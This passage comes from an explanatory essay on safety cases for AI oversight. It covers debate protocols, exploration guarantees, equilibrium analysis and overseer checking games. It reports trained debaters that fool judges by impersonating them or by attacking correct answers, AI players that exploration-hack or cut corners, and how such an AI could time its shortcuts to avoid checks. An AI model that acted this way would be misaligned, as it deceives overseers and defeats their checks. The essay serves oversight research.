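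The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the model isn't giving up much reward by leaving strategies untried. Buhl and colleagues think this is easier to define than the absence of scheming, because it refers only to a measurable reward. One of their ideas is to have a trusted model write many arguments for each debate and keep the best. If the trusted model finds a winning counterargument once in 100 tries on average, 100 tries will produce at least one in 63% of debates. A trained debater that never finds one would then look suspicious. But this works only for arguments that the trusted model can find. Buhl and colleagues say that they don't yet know how to get a robust guarantee, and that the whole safety argument is not strong with current techniques.

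### Training one debater against a fixed opponent

They also suggest keeping one debater's policy fixed, training its opponent further, and seeing whether the fixed debater's reward falls. In a zero-sum game, any fall equals the opponent's gain, so the test estimates exploitability. A clear fall means the pair was not at equilibrium, but it doesn't show why, since the opponent may have learned either to expose a false argument or to mislead the judge.

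Buhl and colleagues would treat a steady reward as evidence that the fixed debater was not exploration hacking. But suppose that debater wins half its debates, could win 60% with an argument it never uses, and has an opponent that already plays the best possible response to its current play. Training the opponent further wouldn't change the debater's reward, so the debater would pass the test while exploration hacking. Training the debater itself wouldn't help either, unless something made it try that argument.

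The test can also miss a departure from equilibrium in the checking game. A quarter of the way around the simple learners' cycle, the AI cuts corners 20% of the time and the overseer checks 41% of the time. If we fix the AI's policy and train the overseer, she gains nothing by changing her rate of checking, so the AI passes. But the pair is not at equilibrium, because the AI would gain about 0.25 per action by always complying. To detect this, we also have to fix the overseer's policy and train the AI.

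In the sketch, both debaters are also copies of the same model. If one copy avoids an argument because of what it would reveal, the other may avoid it for the same reason. A developer could use a different model as the opponent, but a weaker one might fail to find the flaw.

### Making honest play an equilibrium

The second claim needs a debate game in which honest play wins even when the debaters have limited computing power. Older versions of debate fail here because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find. Suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime when it is really the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the claim is false, but nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. The debater divides the possible smaller factors into ten ranges and claims that none of the ranges contains one. One of the ten subclaims is false,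 so an opponent who has to pick one to challenge will pick a true one nine times out of ten. If the debater divides the chosen range into ten again each round, the opponent finds the flaw after five rounds in only one of 100,000 debates.

Buhl and colleagues had in mind prover-estimator debate, a new protocol that appeared in June 2025. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected version. The prover breaks its argument into subclaims, and the estimator assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim, bets on whether its probability is too high or too low, and breaks it down in the next round. A human judges the last subclaim.

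In the example, the estimator can report that exactly one subclaim is false and give each a 90% chance of being true. If the prover bets that a subclaim is true, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so it breaks even on average. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't improve on, so it no longer has to find the flaw.

An honest prover must then be able to win despite the estimator's doubts, which requires a stable argument. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each subclaim has at most a small probability p of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρp of being wrong. Suppose two thirds of all studies find that a drug works. A quarter of those studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with ten essential steps has a ρ of 10, because an error in any step breaks it. If the prover can find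 only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol rejects them, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The 2025 preprint defined stability differently, which led to an error in its main theorem. The July 2026 version corrects the error. A developer who had cited the original theorem in a safety case would have relied on a faulty proof.

The corrected theorems describe equilibria and do not show that training reaches them. One states that the prover answers correctly in all but a share 5ε of cases in every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader. It requires that neither player can gain more than ε/ρ^(d+1) by switching strategy, where *d* is the number of times the prover breaks down a claim. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and *d* = 5, that limit is about 2.4 millionths, while the last bet alone can be worth up to 1. With these values, the theorem also requires the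 stability condition to fail on no more than about 2.4 questions in a million. If training stops slightly further from equilibrium, the prover may still be honest, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct one by a procedure that "cannot be run", because each step uses correct answers that would take exponential time to compute. The estimator needs only modestly more computing power than the prover if each claim has few subclaims, but going from three subclaims to ten raises the theorem's bound on that power by a factor of about seven million.

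They recommend training with a timescale separation, updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. They also suggest that developers can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded. But this works only if the estimator is playing well, since a dishonest prover can earn a high payoff against a weak estimator.

### What trained debaters have done

In an early experiment, described in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on questions about stories. The judge could see only the parts of each story that the debaters quoted. When debaters have no such information advantage, debate has to help a judge who sees the same material they do.

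Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind with maths problems. They trained one model both to solve problems and to criticise solutions, and used a weaker model that never changed as the judge. When they trained a solver without a critic, its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It learned to fool the judge, often by inserting comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% when there was no critic, and at 77.3% when a model was rewarded directly for correct answers.

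The researchers also checked whether play had settled. Because a win rate can stay steady while both sides change in step, they matched solvers and critics from slightly different points in training. Solvers stopped clearly improving after about 40% of the run and critics after about 25%, and there was no clear cycling. This is the best evidence so far that trained debaters can settle. However, the matched versions were only 5% of the run apart, so the comparison could miss a slow cycle, and it can't reveal strategies that neither side tried.

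The solver and critic also did not settle at the honest equilibrium that the sketch needs. The critic's reward rose whenever the solver's fell, so it gained by attacking correct solutions too. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but late in training it rarely conceded. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues think that training will lead debaters to fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

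*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports the same mixture, with one run plotted per method. Solutions became more accurate, but the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply. Wells and colleagues blame the rules, which always reward the critic for a rejection and let it speak last.

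The effect of training the critic is less clear. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a critic with fixed weights did no better than having no critic. But they report that *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from optimising the critic. Gould and colleagues selected the best of several outputs instead of training the model, so they could find only strategies that the model already used fairly often.

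Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on prover-estimator debate. They report that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play, and conclude that training may be unable to reach an equilibrium with good incentives. This is the most direct challenge to the sketch's first claim, but the experiment is a weak test of it. The models had only one billion parameters, and even before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to match correct answers from a stronger model, so it never learned from the zero-sum payoff that the theorems assume.

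### When the judge changes too

The sketch's second claim also requires people's judgements to be sound enough and the simulated judge to reproduce them accurately. Buhl and colleagues worry only about systematic errors in judgement, because they expect random ones to average out over training.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two claims about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between AI models. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead. Weighted voting among several human judges raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Weaker AI judges mostly gained little from debates, and some did worse. This is a problem for developers who use a weaker model to simulate the judge,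 unless the model also learns to revise its judgments as people do.

Developers need to know how people's errors are distributed across questions, because an average accuracy of 57.6% doesn't determine what training would reward. If people had a 57.6% chance of being right on each question, the true answer would win more often than the false one on every question, and training would favour it. If they were always right on 57.6% of questions and always wrong on the rest, training would reward false answers on 42.4% of questions.

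Carro and colleagues gave each participant only one debate, and the debaters were not trained to persuade these judges. The results show that people can revise their beliefs within a debate, but not how they would judge after seeing hundreds of debates by models trained on their decisions. They might learn to spot a trick like the critic's late attack, or get used to it.

If people's judgement changes, the simulated judge becomes outdated. If developers update it, the payoffs change and the debaters may no longer be at equilibrium. In the example with a tolerance of 2.4 millionths, even a tiny shift in average payoffs could take the debaters outside the range that the theorem covers. Continued training could keep up with a judge that changes slowly enough, but developers would have to show after each update that the debaters had reached equilibrium again.

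## What an equilibrium guarantee is worth when play does not settle

Suppose a safety case for the checking game claims that, at equilibrium, at most 15% of actions involve undetected corner-cutting. Like the error limit in the debate sketch, this limit applies only if play has settled. A developer who can't show that play has settled can make a claim with a weaker premise, but that changes both the limit and the evidence needed.

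### Close to equilibrium

The smallest change is to require only that neither side could gain more than a small amount by switching strategy. Take a tolerance of 0.25 per action, which is a quarter of the overseer's equilibrium loss. If she checks a quarter of the time, the AI can't gain by switching, so only her possible gain matters. If the AI never cuts corners, she could gain 0.25 by giving up her checks. If it cuts corners on 27% of actions, she could gain 0.25 by always checking. Any rate of corner-cutting from 0 to 27% is therefore within the tolerance. If her checking rate can vary too, undetected corner-cutting can range from 0 to 21%, so the safety case would have to raise its figure from 15% to 21%.

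A tolerance of 0.01 would keep corner-cutting between 19% and just over 20% at the same checking rate. But whether a gain is small depends on the stakes. If each check and each missed defect affected the overseer a tenth as much, the equilibrium would be the same, but a tolerance of 0.25 would allow the AI to cut corners on up to 87% of actions while she checked a quarter of them.

One measurement isn't enough either. On the cycle where undetected corner-cutting peaks at 31%, the simple learners spend about a seventh of their time at points where neither side could gain more than 0.25 by changing strategy. At other points, the AI could gain more than 1.

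### Searching for a better response

In a large game, nobody can calculate the best response exactly, so developers have to search for one. In *Approximate exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) train a new opponent against a frozen player, much as the debate sketch proposes. They repeat this for each player in a zero-sum game and average the results.

The trained opponent may miss the best response, so the estimate is only a lower bound on exploitability. In a simplified form of no-limit poker, a player who acts at random had a true exploitability of 8.80 big blinds (the larger forced bet) per game, summed over both seats. The trained opponent found 8.71 of this, and a shallow search with a hand-written poker rule found 5.69. Against a player who always calls, the trained opponent found only 1.61 of a possible 2.33, while the search found 2.31.

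A search can also find nothing. In chess, the trained opponent beat an early version of a program but no later ones. Timbers and colleagues think it never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. The tested program still couldn't beat the chess program Stockfish at its stronger settings, so its play wasn't perfect.

A system that plays well against ordinary opponents still needs this kind of test. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that won over 97% of games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, although they lose to human amateurs and were trained with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three ways of defending Go programs and found each defended program still vulnerable to attacks of this type.

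The checking game has a similar problem. The overseer described earlier checks 10% of actions that follow a check and 30% of the rest, or 25% overall. A search limited to fixed rates of corner-cutting would find no gain for the AI. But if the AI cuts a corner only after a check, it gains an average of 1.2 on a quarter of actions, or 0.30 per action overall.

Developers can test the search itself by planting a weakness of known size, much as Timbers and colleagues used poker strategies that they could analyse exactly. The test should also be independent of training. *ApproxED* (2023) trains players to reduce their exploitability, as estimated with learned best responses. If developers measured success with the same responses, they would find out little about weaknesses that those responses can't exploit.

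In deployment, a claim of this kind requires a new search whenever the model or the overseer's habits change. The claim also has to cover both the AI and the overseer. To find out whether the overseer could do better, an organisation needs to know how often the AI cuts corners, so it has to audit a random sample of the actions she didn't check.

### Averages and irreversible harm

If neither side has regret in the long run, undetected corner-cutting in the checking game must average 15% of actions, even if play never settles. Whether that average is enough depends on the harm. Suppose the AI takes 100 actions a week, each undetected cut corner leaves a fault, and staff can repair 20 faults a week. At the equilibrium, 15 faults arrive each week and staff keep up. In the 50-week retraining cycle, the average is only about 12 a week, but 620 faults arrive in the first ten weeks. The backlog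 reaches 420 and takes 21 more weeks to clear. The organisation recovers if the faults do no lasting damage in the meantime.

A guarantee that holds only on average does not protect against irreparable harm. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that the usual goal in learning theory, average regret that falls to zero, implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. Suppose a learner makes 100 mistakes in its first 10,000 rounds and 1,000 in its first million. Its average mistake rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. But if each mistake has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the learner's chance of having avoided one falls from 37% after 10,000 rounds to about 1 in 23,000 after a million.

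Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe in each round and compare the result with what a mentor would achieve. They prove that, in general, a learner that asks its mentor for help less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always avoid one. But such a learner can do almost as well as the mentor if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense and if what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that also have to earn rewards.

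These guarantees don't require play to reach an equilibrium, but they assume the mentor's policy never changes. A person who starts approving prompts without reading them would violate that assumption.

Monitoring an average takes fairly few audits. An organisation that audits about 1,200 randomly chosen actions can estimate a rate near 15% to within two percentage points. Spread over a year, that is 23 audits a week. The estimate for any one week could then be off by 15 percentage points, so detecting bad weeks would take far more audits. The audits must also cover at least one whole cycle, which takes almost a year in the retraining example.

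Catastrophic risk is harder to monitor because, as Plaut and colleagues note, an organisation can observe only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. If the risk were 1% a month, the organisation would have an 89% chance of a first year without a catastrophe. It may be able to record close calls, but only those that leave a visible sign.

### Where play starts

When a game has several equilibria, a claim that play reaches one of them may hold only if play starts in that equilibrium's basin of attraction. In the single-step Oversight Game with an expected harm of 0.3, two equally fast gradient learners reach the safe equilibrium if the AI's asking rate and the overseer's overseeing rate add up to more than two thirds. Suppose a developer observes 50 decisions by each and finds rates of 35% and 40%. The total of 75% is about eight points above the boundary, but the typical sampling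 error in that total is about ten points. With 500 decisions each, the error would be about three points.

The boundary also depends on how the players learn. Suppose the AI starts by asking half the time and the overseer by overseeing a fifth of the time. If they learn at the same speed, they reach the safe equilibrium. If the AI learns four times as fast, it gives up asking before the overseer has learned to respond, and they end up at the unsafe equilibrium.

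Finding where play leads is harder in larger games. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that a fast method exists for computing where replicator learners end up from any starting point, but nobody has proved this. They credit *Swim till You Sink* (2024) with solving an approximate version of the problem.

A developer who relies on a basin of attraction has to measure the starting rates again after every new release or change of staff, since either can move play across the basin's boundary. Tracking the rates over time also helps, because if both are falling in the single-step game, play will reach the unsafe equilibrium unless somebody intervenes.

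### Describing games by their long-run behaviour

Some researchers would stop using equilibrium to describe what players do. Milionis and colleagues conclude from their impossibility theorem that "Nash equilibria are not enough". *Game Dynamics as the Meaning of a Game* (Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2018) proposes studying the states that play is likely to revisit infinitely often. Biggar and colleagues would define a game's meaning as a function that takes a probability distribution over starting points and returns a distribution over long-run outcomes. For gradient learners in the single-step Oversight Game, if every pair of starting rates is equally likely, that function would return a 78% probability of a safe outcome and a 22% probability of an unsafe one. These probabilities are more useful for a safety case than a list of two equilibria, but they are only as reliable as the assumption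 about starting points.

*Sink Equilibria and Convergence* (Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta, 2005) gives a simpler description. An arrow runs from one combination of fixed actions to another whenever a player would make that switch as a best response. A sink equilibrium is a group of combinations in which following the arrows can lead from each one to all the others, but never out of the group. In the ring game, the sink contains six of the nine combinations, leaving out the three in which the AI cuts the corner in the part before the one the overseer inspects.

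In the checking game, the arrows run through all four combinations, so the sink doesn't rule any of them out, but it can still be used to calculate average outcomes. If play spends equal time in each combination, undetected corner-cutting makes up 25% of actions and the overseer loses an average of 1.75 per action, compared with 15% and 1 at the Nash equilibrium.

Economists and computer scientists already measure performance at equilibrium in a similar way. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009) uses the "price of anarchy", which compares the worst Nash equilibrium with the best possible outcome. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) derives guarantees for the corresponding "price of sinking", which covers play that never converges. But the figures depend on how long play stays in each combination.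 The gradient learners in the checking game average 15% undetected corner-cutting, not 25%.

The other main proposal uses chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if play that starts there can return with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. *α-Rank* (2019) reports that every pair of strategies is chain recurrent in matching pennies, a coin game with the same cycle of best responses as the checking game. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) shows that this holds for any zero-sum game whose equilibrium mixes all the actions. It also holds for the checking game, because small nudges can move play from one ring to a slightly larger one, and eventually to the edge.

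*The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) acknowledges that the whole strategy space meets its criteria for a solution concept but isn't an enlightening answer. That answer is also no use to a safety case, because nothing an organisation could observe in deployment would contradict it. Milionis and colleagues consider the chain recurrent set too sensitive to small changes in the learning rule and prefer a coarser description called a Morse decomposition.

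Each attractor, or long-run outcome, of replicator learning contains at least one sink equilibrium. Researchers had hoped that sinks and attractors would correspond exactly, but Biggar and Papadimitriou (2025), in *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, constructed a two-player game with two sinks and only one attractor. A developer who found a safe sink and an unsafe one therefore couldn't assume that play near the safe one would stay there. Sinks and attractors do correspond exactly in zero-sum games, potential games and some others.

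### Equilibrium as a design target

Equilibrium analysis can also be useful even if players never reach equilibrium. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, so the designer of a market or training method can at least ask whether behaviour at equilibrium would be acceptable.

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use equilibrium in this way. They train one language model to play both an attacker, who writes prompts, and a defender, who answers them. The game is zero-sum, and the defender scores −1 for an unsafe answer and at least 0 for a safe one. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender answers every prompt safely. If some prompt led to an unsafe answer, the attacker could use it every time, and the defender would score −1. The defender could then do better by refusing every prompt,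 which scores at least 0, so the players would not be at an equilibrium.

Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one. A designer can still use it to choose between games, because a game with unsafe equilibria is a poor choice even if training works perfectly.

However, the theorem depends on the game's rules and payoffs. Liu and colleagues say that it still applies when the rules forbid the defender from refusing harmless prompts. But their proof uses a defender that refuses everything, which those rules exclude, so they would need to show that some permitted defender is always safe. The proof also requires the attacker to gain whatever the defender loses. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains attackers and defenders without this condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to its method.

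*MAGIC* (2026) also points out that if the defender's answers are random, the theorem guarantees only that its average score on each prompt is at least 0. If a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one scores −1, the guarantee allows a prompt to get an unsafe answer half the time. *MAGIC* offers its own theorem for a game in which the players move in turn, and it covers every answer that the defender might give at equilibrium. A developer who relied on either theorem would still have to keep training new attackers against the deployed model to test whether it was near equilibrium.

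### Guarantees that need no convergence

Some claims hold at every moment, even if play never settles. One type uses an invariant set, a set of strategies that play never leaves once inside. If the simple learners start with the AI cutting corners on 30% of actions and the overseer checking 25%, their strategies stay on a closed loop where undetected corner-cutting never exceeds 23%. This bound holds only if they learn continuously. With a step size of 0.05, the swings double in about 15 steps, and undetected corner-cutting peaks above 31%. A developer would want an invariant set that nearby play also returns to, and would have to monitor whether the swings were growing.

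Dominance is more robust. An action is dominant if it is a player's best choice whatever the other player does. If a rule keeps the overseer's checking rate at 30% or more, complying becomes dominant for the AI, because cutting corners loses it at least 0.4 per action. Complying then remains the AI's best choice even if her rate never settles. A gradient learner that began by cutting every corner would stop cutting corners within about two and a half periods of the earlier cycle. With a minimum rate of 26%, it could take almost 13 periods.

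This claim still assumes that the AI's behaviour responds to its payoffs. A model may keep cutting corners if its weights no longer change or if it never tries complying. The developer would therefore have to monitor whether corner-cutting was falling, as well as whether the overseer was keeping to the minimum.

Worst-case bounds assume nothing about how the AI learns. If the overseer checks a randomly chosen 25% of actions and her checks are perfect, undetected corner-cutting can't exceed 75% of actions on average. This limit is much weaker than the 15% at equilibrium with the same amount of checking. To guarantee 15% whatever the AI does, she would have to check 85% of actions.

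If the overseer checks everything, she catches every cut corner and loses no more than she would at the Nash equilibrium. Reaching equilibrium would therefore gain her nothing she couldn't get on her own. But she needs four times as many checks as at equilibrium, and a team of reviewers may not have the time.

These bounds are also the simplest to monitor, because they depend only on the overseer's side. The organisation needs a record of how many actions she checked, evidence that the AI couldn't predict which ones, and an estimate of how often a check catches a cut corner. It can get this estimate by planting known defects among the actions under review. If reviewers miss 40 of 100 planted defects, checking everything would limit undetected corner-cutting to about 40%, provided the AI's cut corners were no harder to spot than the planted defects. Training could make the cut corners harder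 to spot, so the organisation would need to update the planted defects using any real ones that reviewers had missed.
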